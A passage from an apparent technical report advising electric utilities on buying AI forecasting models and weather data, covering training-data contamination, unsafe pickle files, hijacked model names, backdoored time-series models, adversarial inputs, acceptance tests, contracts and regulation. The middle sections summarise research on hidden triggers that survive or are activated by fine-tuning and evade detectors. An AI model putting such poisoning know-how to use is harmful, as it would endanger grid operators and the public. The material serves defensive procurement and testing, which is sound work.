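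The developers of these models generally list their training datasets, and the Chronos developers also released the training files. But *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) puts TimesFM's training data at 100 billion time points, far too many for a buyer to check individually.

A utility learns much less about a model from a vendor's hosted forecast, because it receives only the predicted load or output. East Bay Community Energy bought load forecasts of this kind from Myst AI. EPRI describes a trial for a utility in the south-eastern United States in which nine commercial providers forecast the output of four solar sites over three months. Accuracy varied considerably between providers and sites, and some vendors beat the reference forecasts by wide margins. A trial like this shows how well a hosted model works at the buyer's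 sites, but not how the vendor trained it.

| Purchase | What developers usually publish | What the buyer can inspect | What the buyer may inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weather model run in-house | Training datasets and years | Weights, code and forecasts for past dates | Errors in ERA5 or later analyses |
| General time-series model | List of datasets, sometimes the data | Weights, code and the effect of fine-tuning | Overlap with the test period |
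| Hosted forecast | Types of input | Delivered forecasts | Either of these, plus unannounced changes |

Any of the three could contain a hidden trigger. The risk is probably greatest for a model from an unknown developer, who has no reputation to lose.

### Test data the model has already seen

Published accuracy scores don't reliably predict performance on new data, because a model may have been trained on the data used to test it. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 time-series models and found that only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of them. For example, the developers of Lag-Llama and Timer trained their models on an Australian electricity demand dataset that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used to test theirs on supposedly unseen data. Copies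 of the same data also circulate under other names and at other scales, so a buyer can't find every overlap by comparing dataset names.

A pretrained model can have an unfairly low test error even if it has never seen the test series. If its training data includes Boston's demand during a heat wave, it has indirect information about Hartford's demand on the same days. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues trained a small model with and without this kind of overlap, and its error changed by about 12% on average. Suppose a pretrained model's true error at a utility is 600 MW and overlap lowers it by 12% in the test, to 528 MW. The model would beat a local model with an error of 560 MW, although the local model would do better on new days.

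The benefit of having seen test data during training can also be small. Yang and colleagues compared US rain gauge records with the released Chronos training files and found exact matches for 299 of 300 test periods. They tested Chronos on these periods and on records from similar gauges outside the files. After adjusting for differences in difficulty, they estimated that any advantage from familiarity was at most 5.2% of the model's error score, or 5.7% if nearby gauges are treated as related.

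One likely reason is that Chronos was trained on each day of a gauge's record only about once. When the researchers planted copies of test periods in the training data of six models, five forecast those periods measurably better only after 8 to 80 exposures. The sixth, a version of Moirai, showed no effect after 320. These results cover daily rainfall, so overlap could matter more for electricity demand.

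*A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from demand forecasting. Chronos-2 had the lowest average error for a group of Portuguese customers, whose earlier demand was in its training data. It did much worse than the best locally trained models on the load of TransnetBW, a German grid operator. The overlap with its training data may explain part of this difference, but Chronos-2 also came second on a set of German neighbourhood circuits, and most of its large errors at TransnetBW occurred around holidays.

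### Unsafe files and reused names

Opening a model file can run a program. Many developers store their models in pickle, a Python format that contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add harmful ones. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. It found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

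The Safetensors and GGUF formats are safer than pickle because they store the weights as plain data. A utility should use one of them where it can and delete any pickle version, since *PickleBall* (2025) notes that developers often keep the old file after converting a model. The precaution also applies to models from public weather centres, as ECMWF released the first operational version of AIFS as a PyTorch checkpoint, a file type that can contain pickle data.

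If only a pickle file is available, the utility can scan it and then convert it on an isolated computer, but scanners make mistakes. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and another scanner missed every example of an attack they had discovered. Their own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Because they built both the scanner and the collection, the detection rate may be lower for attacks they did not anticipate.

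A safe format does not help if the utility downloads the wrong model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that anyone could register a Hugging Face account name after its owner had deleted it. Software that requested a model by its old name would then receive whatever the new owner had uploaded. The researchers took over abandoned account names whose models Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered, and the test models they uploaded gave them access to the systems that ran those models. Google now scans for abandoned models every day.

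It can be hard for a utility to notice that a model name now leads to someone else's model. When a developer moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so the utility's software keeps working. If the developer deletes the old account and someone else registers its name, the same request returns the new owner's model. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* also describes impostors who register names similar to those of well-known companies.

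Security experts recommend pinning a model to a specific commit (a fixed version of its repository) and storing it in a trusted location, according to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*. The utility can then load only its own copy and check the hash each time. It should pin the repository's code as well as the weights, because some models need both to run. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool in 2025 that developers can use to sign their models, but the utility still has to confirm that the signing key or identity belongs to the developer.

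These measures protect the utility's computers and confirm that it has the intended file. They don't show how the model will respond to a particular input.

### Hidden triggers in forecasting models

A model with a backdoor forecasts normally until a particular pattern appears in its recent inputs, then produces a false forecast that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker usually needs access twice, first to corrupt the training and later to put the pattern into the live data.

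BackTime (Lin et al., 2024) was the first attack of this kind on models that forecast several related series. It covered 12 forecast steps, or half a day of hourly values. *BadTime* (2025) extended the range to 720 steps, or 30 days. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the false values appear some time after the trigger, so an engineer who looks only at the latest inputs might miss the cause.

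*Mind the Intention*, a study by Chen and colleagues, examined the effect on grid operation by simulating four small distribution networks that schedule equipment from forecasts of local resources such as solar panels. The attacker could corrupt the training data and see the forecasts and resulting schedules, but did not know the model's internal details.

The corrupted model was almost as accurate as a clean one on normal inputs. On the network with 33 connection points, its average error was 0.172, compared with 0.163. When the trigger appeared, costs in one scheduling task were 18.5% above the lowest possible, compared with 1.3% for the clean model. Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at finding the poisoned data. In one example, a falsely high solar forecast left batteries undercharged, so the network had to buy power at peak prices.

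As in the earlier attack simulations, no operator could question the schedule, so the cost figures are probably too high. The accuracy figures are more worrying for a buyer, because an error of 0.172 instead of 0.163 would not make anyone suspicious.

### Whether retraining removes a trigger

Fine-tuning on clean local data weakens a trigger but does not reliably remove it. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 existing defences on forecasting models and adds a new one. The table gives the results for road traffic data, averaged over three models. Each number is the average distance between the triggered forecast and the attacker's target, so a higher number means a less successful attack.

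| Defence | Simple fixed trigger | BackTime trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 30.9 | 18.2 |
| TimeGuard | 104.7 | 39.3 |

Fine-tuning helped much less against BackTime than against the simple trigger, and it raised the error on normal data by about 8% in both cases. TimeGuard did better because it excludes suspicious parts of the data during training, so a developer can use it but a utility that buys finished weights cannot. Methods that look for triggers in live inputs performed little better than chance and slowed forecasting considerably.

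Retraining can even activate a trigger. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built image models that behaved normally on release and responded to the trigger only after the buyer fine-tuned them on clean images. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time. Six of the seven defences they tried could not reliably remove the trigger without damaging the model, and the seventh works only on one family of models.

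The attacker in Jin and colleagues' study has to anticipate what the buyer will use the model for, which would be easy with a model advertised for load forecasting. The study covers only images, so it is unclear whether the method would work on forecasting models. Retraining also defeats some triggers completely. The success rate of an older image attack fell from 99% to zero when the buyer retrained every layer. A utility should therefore fine-tune to improve accuracy, but should not rely on this to make an untrusted model safe.

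### Sensitivity to altered inputs

A model with no hidden trigger can still respond too strongly to altered inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, altered the recent history that they gave to six general time-series models. Some of their simulated attackers knew the whole model, while others had only query access. For a dataset of electricity use, the average increases in forecast error were:

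| Model | Attacker knows the whole model | Attacker can only query it |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 2,725% | 145% |
| Moirai | 31% | 6% |
| Chronos | Not tested | 5% |

The full-knowledge attack does not work directly on Chronos, which converts its inputs into discrete steps, so the low figure in the Chronos row is only weak evidence of robustness. An attacker can download the published weights of all three models. Fine-tuning a model and keeping the new weights private would leave the attacker knowing less about it, though probably not nothing.

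The very large figure for TimesFM calls for some caution because it averages over attacks that changed between a quarter and all of the input values, and the largest permitted changes were too big to call subtle. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions older than Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0. They altered past values of the series being forecast (meter readings, for a load model) and did not test false weather inputs.

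Giving a model 512 past values instead of 128 improved its ordinary forecasts but increased its error under attack more than sevenfold. Hertel and colleagues found that Chronos-2 needs more than a week of hourly history to forecast load well, but gains little from using its maximum of about 11 months instead of one month. A month of history therefore seems sensible, because it keeps most of the accuracy and leaves an attacker fewer values to alter.

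### An acceptance test

The most useful comparison is with a simple model that the utility has trained itself, such as a regression on temperature, hour and type of day. If the pretrained model is no more accurate than the simple model, the utility has little reason to accept the extra risk. A stronger local model can also be quick to train. Hertel and colleagues trained the most accurate model for TransnetBW in less than 12 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time spent choosing its settings.

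The two models being compared should receive the same weather inputs. In *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting*, Hong, Lee and Shi (2026) found that weather data reduced average error by 1.62 percentage points for iTransformer but only 0.52 for PatchTST, both trained locally. PatchTST was most often the best model without weather data, so a test that omits weather data could favour the wrong model.

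As in the sensitivity test for suppliers, the weather inputs should be archived forecasts. Kaljevic and colleagues show how much this can matter in their test on the unnamed utility, where temperature was the only weather input. They added random noise to the future temperatures, scaled to the errors of a simple statistical forecast:

| Future temperature | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet, trained locally |
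|---|---|---|
| Not given | 2.69% | 3.14% |
| Exact | 1.99% | 2.24% |
| With normal noise | 2.58% | 2.47% |
| With five times the noise | 5.62% | 5.33% |

Chronos-2 is more accurate than TimesNet when given exact temperatures, but less accurate when the temperatures are noisy. With five times the noise, both models are much less accurate than with no temperature forecast. The noise in this test was independent from hour to hour, whereas a real forecast is often too warm or too cold for a whole afternoon. Testing the models on a utility's own archive may therefore give a different ranking.

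The test period must begin after the last date in the pretrained model's training data, including any data from later fine-tuning. This can leave little data to test on. For WeatherNext 3, whose training data ends in June 2026, a buyer in early December has only five months of unseen weather and no full winter. If the vendor of a hosted model doesn't disclose the last training date, the buyer can run a live trial and store each forecast before the outcome is known.

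A short test may not separate two good models. Suppose the pretrained model beats the local one by 20 MW on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 100 MW and a day-to-day correlation of 0.3. After 90 days, the standard error of the average is 14 MW, so the advantage is only 1.4 standard errors. After a year, it is 2.8.

The buyer can also check for overlap by comparing results from before and after the training cutoff. The newer days may simply be easier or harder. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall after Chronos's release was easier to forecast, by about twice the difference they were trying to measure. Running the local model on the same days largely solves this problem, as in this invented example:

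| Test days | Pretrained model's error | Local model's error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 450 MW | 500 MW | 50 MW |
| After the cutoff | 520 MW | 530 MW | 10 MW |

Both models were less accurate on the newer days, and the pretrained model lost most of its advantage. One likely explanation is overlap, and another is that customers' habits changed in a way that affected the pretrained model more. In either case, the buyer should expect an advantage closer to 10 MW than to 50 MW. The comparison works only if the local model did not train on any of the test days.

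The buyer should also check the accuracy measure. About 73% of the days in Yang and colleagues' rainfall data were dry, and small and large models scored exactly the same on one common measure in at least 97% of test periods. Solar forecasts have a similar problem at night, when every model correctly predicts zero, so the buyer should score daylight hours separately.

Extreme days need separate scores, but a test period of a few months may contain none. The buyer can add older heat waves and cold spells, but the model may have seen them in training, so a small error on those days is only weak evidence in its favour. A large error is still strong evidence against it. Holidays also need separate scores. At TransnetBW, Chronos-2 predicted too much load before Christmas, and its forecasts were slow to return to normal levels after New Year. Adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays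 reduced its errors, but several locally trained models remained more accurate.

Once the utility accepts a model, it should store a fixed set of inputs with the resulting forecasts, and rerun the model on those inputs after every update. Two hundred cases could cover ordinary days, extreme weather, holidays, missing values and deliberately false temperatures. If the pinned model has not changed, the new forecasts should match the old ones except for small rounding differences between computers. For models that draw random samples, the analyst also has to fix the random seed.

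After an intended update, the analyst should compare the changes for each type of day, since an overall average can hide a large change on hot afternoons. Hertel and colleagues found that monthly retraining gave more accurate forecasts than yearly retraining. A utility that retrains monthly will want to automate the rerun.

With a hosted forecast, the utility usually cannot choose the model's inputs. When the vendor updates the model, the utility can ask it to rerun a fixed set of past dates with the new version, using only the weather forecasts that were available then. The vendor could also deliver forecasts from the old and new versions side by side for several weeks.

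None of these tests is likely to find a hidden trigger, because the test inputs would have to include the pattern that activates it. Keeping the local model running after the purchase gives the utility some protection. If the two models' forecasts normally differ by about 150 MW, an alarm at 450 MW would catch a triggered error of 600 MW, though it would also go off on some holidays. The alarm would not reliably catch a false weather feed, because both models would receive the same wrong temperature.

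## What contracts and regulation require of a weather supplier

Many of the checks described so far need the supplier's help. The supplier may have to name its sources, announce a new model version or rerun old forecasts. It has little reason to do any of this unless its contract requires it, and standard terms rarely do. Regulators in the United States and Europe require many utilities to manage supplier risks, but it is often unclear whether their rules cover weather feeds.

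### What suppliers promise

Public weather centres promise less than other suppliers. The US National Weather Service offers its data "as is" and accepts no liability for losses from using it. ECMWF publishes forecasts under a Creative Commons licence that excludes any warranty of accuracy. Neither lets users of free data audit its systems.

The centres often do more than their terms require. ECMWF, for example, announced its May 2026 upgrade in advance. But smaller changes can come at short notice. Canada's weather service, ECCC (2026), began telling users on 23 February 2026 that it would end HelloWeather, a telephone forecast service, and withdrew it on 16 March along with the matching audio files on its data server. Three weeks' notice is enough for a change like this, but a utility that had to retrain a load model would need longer.

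Companies that sell weather data through an API usually promise uptime, the share of time the service is available. That promise doesn't cover the accuracy of the data. OpenWeather, a British company, has advertised uptime from 95% on its cheapest plans to 99.9% for large customers.

Large vendors such as DTN and The Weather Company negotiate a separate contract with each utility and seldom publish them. The terms for The Weather Company's public websites do not guarantee accuracy. In business data contracts generally, suppliers tend to cap their liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses, which could include most of what a bad forecast costs a utility. Suppliers in these contracts describe their sources in broad terms, as the weather vendors' brochures do, and often offer a security certificate instead of an audit.

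A standard breach-notice clause requires the vendor to report the theft of personal or confidential data. Weather data is neither, so if an intruder altered the temperature data sent to a utility, the clause would not require the vendor to report it.

Crowdsourced networks offer little assurance that they will continue. The UK Met Office will close its Weather Observations Website (WOW) at the end of 2026. Belgium's weather service, RMI, invites owners to register their stations again on its own platform, but RMI's *Migrating an existing WOW station* says they cannot transfer their measurement history. MesoWest, a University of Utah service that collects station data, is due to close on 31 December 2026. *MesoWest Going Offline. University of Utah Professor Retiring*, a forum post that quotes that date, says data from stations around Texas had already stopped. A utility that trains on data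 from either network should save the history now, if the licence permits.

### When a feed is available but wrong

Vendors usually measure uptime by whether their server answers requests. In a 30-day month, a promise of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime, and a promise of 95% allows 36 hours. Consider an invented month in which a feed had three faults:

| Condition of the feed | Hours | Counts as uptime |
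|---|---|---|
| Correct and current | 635 | Yes |
| Server did not answer | 1 | No |
| Old forecast repeated | 12 | Yes |
| Forecast for the wrong station | 72 | Yes |

The vendor's service was down for one hour that month, which is 99.86% uptime, but the utility had a usable forecast for only 88% of the month. If the contract promised 99.9% uptime, the vendor would owe a small credit for the one-hour outage and nothing for the other 84 hours without a usable forecast. An uptime clause also would not have covered the false zeros that one provider sent for 34 Australian plants in August 2025.

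An uptime clause can also penalise a vendor for taking a server offline as a precaution. *Impossible d'accéder à Météo France* (Boero, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Météo-France closed all its websites, including the one that carries its weather warnings. It had learned of two critical flaws in PHP, a widely used web programming language, and wanted time to analyse the patch. A vendor facing penalties for every hour offline might keep a vulnerable server running instead. The contract should therefore excuse a precautionary shutdown if the vendor gives immediate notice and can deliver the data another way.

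The liability cap matters more than the uptime figure when a forecast is wrong. Suppose a vendor charges $60,000 a year, and a false temperature makes the load forecast 600 MW too low for five hours. The utility has to buy 3,000 MWh at short notice. If that power costs $100 per MWh more than it would have a day ahead, the loss is $300,000. A cap of one year's fees would cover a fifth of it, and a credit of 10% of the monthly fee would be $500. Utilities can't expect a small vendor to cover all such losses, so clauses that get errors corrected sooner are probably worth more than a higher cap.

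### What one buyer asked for

A tender from DME, a Texas municipal utility, shows what a buyer may ask of a weather forecaster. DME wanted a proven, commercially available, "utility grade" service and excluded products still in development. Bidders had to state the cost for each year of a three-year term, say how long implementation would take, and give a short demonstration. They also had to offer a two-week free trial of everything they quoted and supply data in both US and metric units. DME asked for separate prices for probability forecasts so that vendors without them could still bid.

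These are reasonable conditions for buying a working product. The request for both sets of units is useful, although each value still needs a unit label. But the general conditions do not require the vendor to state where the forecasts come from, how it will announce changes, or what happens to the data when the contract ends. DME left the minimum technical requirements to a separate specification.

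The trial lets DME's engineers test the connection and see the format, but two weeks is too short to compare accuracy. Suppose a new vendor's daily error averages 0.5°F less than the current vendor's, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 2°F and a day-to-day correlation of 0.3. After 14 days, the standard error of the average difference is 0.73°F, which is larger than the 0.5°F advantage. After a year it is 0.14°F. A buyer can get most of a year's data without waiting by asking each bidder for archived forecasts, stored as issued, for the utility's own stations. The buyer would still need proof that the bidder did not improve the forecasts afterwards.

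### The La Crosse dispute

A vendor can also fail because of a company its customers have no contract with. La Crosse Technology sold its Star Météo home weather stations in France from 2007 to 2021. These stations received forecasts from Météo-France over a paging network run by e*Message France, whereas most home stations estimate the coming weather from local air pressure. In a manual for one model, La Crosse Technology told buyers they would always have reliable forecasts for their area.

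In January 2026, e*Message went into court-ordered liquidation. *Des milliers de stations météo privées de… météo* (Olivier, 2026) reports that a new operator took over the network and transmissions continued for some weeks. The signal to 400,000 stations stopped in mid-May because of a commercial disagreement between La Crosse and e*Message, according to franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026). La Crosse said it had tried mediation but found it difficult to communicate with the companies involved. It learned on 29 May that the shutdown was permanent.

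The stations still showed the time, temperature and humidity, and Météo-France still produced forecasts. But the link between them had failed, and La Crosse had no other way to reach devices without an internet connection. La Crosse offered owners outside the warranty period help choosing a newer model, and had announced no compensation by early June.

This was a commercial failure that affected households, and nobody altered any data. A utility could switch to another feed far more easily than these owners could, but it would need to know that a subcontractor was in trouble. Here, the signal was lost about four months after the liquidation. A contract that required the vendor to report a critical subcontractor's insolvency would have given the customer that time to prepare.

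### What security certificates cover

Vendors often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A utility that buys weather data should ask for processing integrity, which covers whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time. The accountant tests the vendor's controls but does not compare its forecasts with measured temperatures, so a vendor that correctly processed a false reading from Bradley airport could still receive a clean report.

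A SOC 2 report can leave out the controls of companies the vendor relies on, an approach accountants call the carve-out method. The utility should check for this in the report's description of the system, because the excluded companies may include the cloud host or a station network.

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a vendor's system for managing information security meets the standard. It normally lasts three years, with annual checks. The certificate applies only to a stated scope, which could include the vendor's head office but not the team that runs its forecasting models. A buyer should read the scope along with the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has chosen.

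Both documents are useful evidence that a supplier guards against stolen passwords and careless software changes, but neither shows how accurate a forecast is or how much of it comes from ECMWF.

### Whether US grid rules cover a weather feed

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the US grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The main standard for suppliers is CIP-013, which requires a utility to have a plan to manage cybersecurity risks in its supply chain. Under the version now in force, CIP-013-2, the plan must address how vendors report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the utility verifies that software is genuine, and how it controls vendors' remote access.

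The standard applies to "high and medium impact" control systems and to some of the equipment that protects them. Under NERC's definition, a device belongs to such a system only if its failure or misuse would harm grid equipment or operations "within 15 minutes". A day-ahead load forecast would normally fall outside this definition because operators have hours to correct it, but a forecast that feeds directly into automatic dispatch might qualify. In the Australian incident, the grid's frequency left its normal band seven minutes after the false zeros began.

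A weather feed does not automatically come into scope because it supplies a covered control system. The utility must assess risks from "procuring and installing vendor equipment and software" and from "transitions from one vendor(s) to another vendor(s)". NERC keeps this wording in a new draft, which Johnson (2026) presents in *2025-06 Project Update*. A data subscription may involve no installation. Replacing a weather vendor is a transition, but the requirement concerns procurement for covered systems.

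ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirement in Depth Part 3* (2019) gives a broader reading. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. It advised that the plan applies to services "directly related to" a high or medium impact system, whether or not a contract exists. That reading would probably include a feed that goes straight into a control system:

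| Use of weather data | Likely position under CIP-013 |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead load forecast on an office network | Outside |
| Cloud forecast that operators read on a separate screen | Outside |
| Forecasting server on the control system's protected network | Server covered by the new draft; feed uncertain |
| Forecast sent directly to real-time dispatch software | Possibly inside |

An auditor could disagree with any of these. The third row depends on where the utility puts the server. A device that shares a protected network with a control system is a protected cyber asset, even if its own failure would cause no harm within 15 minutes. CIP-013-2 does not cover these assets, but in Order No. 912, FERC (2025) directed NERC to include them because an attacker could use one to reach the control system. FERC declined to extend the order to low-impact systems.

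Even where CIP-013 applies, it gives a utility little help with false weather data. It is designed to keep malicious software and intruders out of control systems. A note in the standard excludes contract terms, and the vendor's compliance with them, from its scope.

In Order No. 912, FERC declined to make utilities "validate data received from vendors". This data is what vendors say about their own security during procurement, such as their answers to questionnaires. FERC had proposed mandatory validation in 2024 but dropped it after utilities and other commenters objected. They asked how a utility could prove compliance, and said that checking was costly and that utilities had little leverage over vendors. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wanted NERC to use existing certifications. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, supported certificates but opposed making them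 mandatory. FERC agreed that relying on unchecked answers is a security risk and encouraged utilities to check voluntarily.

FERC did order three other changes. Utilities will have to repeat a risk assessment if too much time passes before they deploy a product, reassess vendors and products periodically after deployment, and record and respond to the risks they find. NERC's draft, CIP-013-4, sets the time limit before deployment at 24 months for high-impact systems and 36 months for medium-impact ones. It lets each utility choose how often to reassess after deployment.

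Reassessing a weather vendor at fixed intervals matters less than reassessing it after events such as a change of owner. NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) says that a utility can assess the new owner after an acquisition. A utility no longer reassesses a vendor that has ceased operations, though the vendor's products remain subject to the standard. This works for a relay, which keeps functioning after its maker closes, but a weather feed stops when its vendor does, so the utility needs an exit plan in advance.

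NERC planned a first comment period and ballot on the new rules from 26 May to 9 July 2026 and has to finish the project by 21 May 2027. The standard would take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter at least 18 months after approval, so approval on 1 December 2027, for example, would mean an effective date of 1 July 2029.

Another version of CIP-013 will take effect first. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised security standards, which adapt the rules to virtual machines and shared hardware. They include CIP-013-3 and take effect on 1 July 2028, although utilities may adopt them early, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). NERC is also reviewing its security standards for gaps around cloud services and AI, as ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter November 2025* (2025) notes. That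 review could eventually settle how the standards apply to cloud-based forecasts.

### European rules

European law comes closer to covering the data itself. The NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national law, covers medium and large electricity suppliers, network operators and producers, among others. It defines security to include the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data that a system stores, transmits or processes. An intruder who changes temperature records in a utility's archive therefore causes a security problem under the directive, even if the system stays online.

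NIS2 also requires these companies to manage the security of their relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers", which include the weather vendor. This duty does not clearly extend to the vendor's own suppliers, such as a station network or a weather centre. However, companies must consider the overall quality of a direct supplier's products and security practices, so a utility could reasonably ask about upstream sources. Weather services are not one of the directive's listed sectors, so a vendor may have no duties of its own unless it qualifies in another way, for instance as a cloud provider.

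The utility must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A vendor's failure to disclose an incident does not trigger these deadlines, but it leaves the utility operating on false data.

The electricity network code on cybersecurity, a 2024 EU regulation, adds duties for companies whose failure could seriously disrupt cross-border electricity flows. Authorities identify these companies using impact thresholds. The code's supply-chain provisions cover "ICT services", which EU law defines as mainly "the transmission, storing, retrieving or processing of information". A weather API fits that description, but its importance to the utility's operations is harder to establish. A transmission operator that uses one vendor's wind forecast to plan exchanges with neighbouring countries has a stronger case for including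 its weather feed than a small distributor does. The provisions also address audit rights and subcontractors, which CIP-013 leaves to the contracting parties.

The EU's AI Act sets the most specific duties on data, but they probably do not apply to most load forecasts. The act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as "safety components" in the supply of electricity. Its introductory text describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Utilities need load forecasts for normal operation, so an ordinary forecasting model does not fit this description well. A model that decides when to shut off a power line because high winds could cause it to start a fire is more likely to qualify. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in critical infrastructure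 is high-risk.

The act requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and to make it as free of errors as possible for its purpose. They must also suitably protect these systems against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause model errors. A utility that develops its own high-risk system has these duties and would need its weather vendor's help to meet them.

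These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI systems built into products that already fall under EU safety laws, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. A utility signing a three-year weather contract now should write the necessary disclosures into it, because the contract will still be running when the duties begin.

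### Guidance without legal force

Government guidance addresses weather data more directly than the binding US rules do, but only as one kind of AI data. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on AI data security. They recommend tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. The three main risks they identify are the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives. A vendor's unannounced model upgrade could look like drift to a utility, so the recommended monitoring would be useful even if nobody attacked the feed.

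In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and other partners issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, decide whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. If a forecast feeds dispatch software, a utility following this advice should be able to explain how its operators would notice and override a false forecast.

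NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is also advisory, as is a NERC guideline on procurement language. The guideline's draft was open for comment until 15 August 2025, according to NERC's *Standards Compliance Bulletin* (2025). Utilities can cite such documents in negotiations, because it is harder for a vendor to dismiss a request as unusual when it follows official advice.

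### Clauses that would close the gaps

A utility could add the following clauses to a standard contract. The periods and percentages are starting points for negotiation.

1. Identity of the data. The supplier labels each value with its station, units, issue time and product version, and marks estimated values. It warrants that its documented process produced the value.
2. Sources. The supplier names every weather centre, model and station network that contributes more than 10% of a forecast, and gives the range of each share over the past year. It updates the list every three months.
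3. Changes. The supplier gives 60 days' notice before changing a station, an upstream model or a correction method. It delivers the old and new versions together for 30 days and provides at least a year of past forecasts from the new version. If it must make an urgent change, it tells the utility within 24 hours.
4. Wrong data. The supplier reports any material error within four hours of discovering it, whatever the cause, and lists the affected stations and hours. It provides corrected values separately and preserves the originals.
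5. Security incidents. The supplier reports unauthorised access to any system that produces or delivers the data within 24 hours of detecting it, even if it has found no altered values.
6. Usable service. An hour counts towards uptime only if the feed is current, refers to the right station and passes checks that both parties have agreed.
7. Subcontractors. The supplier places the same reporting duties on its critical subcontractors where it can. It tells the utility within two working days if one becomes insolvent, changes owner or threatens to end the service, and it maintains a second delivery route.
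8. Records and audit. The supplier keeps delivered data and processing logs for three years. After a serious error, an independent auditor may examine them.
9. Exit. The utility may keep the data and the models it trained on them. The supplier continues the service for six months after either side ends the contract, if the utility asks.

Vendors will object to the cost. Sending notices and labeling data take little extra work, but providing past forecasts and parallel versions costs more, especially if the vendor runs its own physical model. The utility may have to pay for them. In the earlier example, an extra $20,000 a year would be worthwhile if it prevented one $300,000 loss every 15 years.

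An insolvent vendor may be unable to provide the six more months of service promised in the last clause, so the utility still needs its own copies of everything the vendor has delivered.

Vendors can fairly treat the exact weights in a blend as a trade secret, so the second clause requires only ranges. If a vendor still refuses, it could give the figures to an independent auditor, who would tell the utility only how much of the forecast depends on each major centre. Public centres will not agree to any of these terms for free data, so the utility has to rely on its own checks or on a vendor that takes responsibility for monitoring the centres' notices.

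The hardest objection concerns accuracy. No vendor can guarantee tomorrow's temperature, and a fixed limit on errors would punish it for difficult weather. A fairer test compares the vendor with a free public forecast for the same stations and days, such as the National Blend of Models. The figures below are invented:

| Month | Vendor's error | Public forecast's error | Fixed limit of 3°F | No more than 10% worse than public forecast |
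|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy | 4.0°F | 4.2°F | Fails | Passes |
| Calm | 2.4°F | 1.8°F | Passes | Fails |

The fixed limit penalises the vendor in the month when its forecast was worth buying, and passes it in the month when the free public forecast was much better. But if the test is a comparison with the public forecast, a vendor's safest way to pass is to copy it. That would make the vendor's errors more like everyone else's and reduce the value of having a second supplier. A utility that buys a feed because it is independent should therefore use a generous margin, and score very hot and very cold days separately.

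Small utilities may lack the leverage to get all nine clauses, a problem that utilities also raised with FERC. They can gain some leverage by buying jointly with neighbours. A utility that can get only two clauses should probably choose advance notice of changes and prompt notice of wrong data. Both are easy for the vendor to provide, and they cover upgrades and accidental faults, which are much more common than deliberate attacks.

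## Combining suppliers and recovering from a bad feed

A contract can require a vendor to report wrong data within hours, but the control room may need its load forecast before then. A utility with several weather feeds can combine them in a way that limits the damage from a bad one. It also needs a plan for removing a bad feed and repairing any model trained on it.

### How blending rules treat an outlier

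Suppose three vendors forecast 30, 31 and 38°C for tomorrow afternoon. The average is 33°C and the median is 31°C. If load rises by 300 MW per degree, a utility that uses the average will expect 600 MW more load than one that uses the median.

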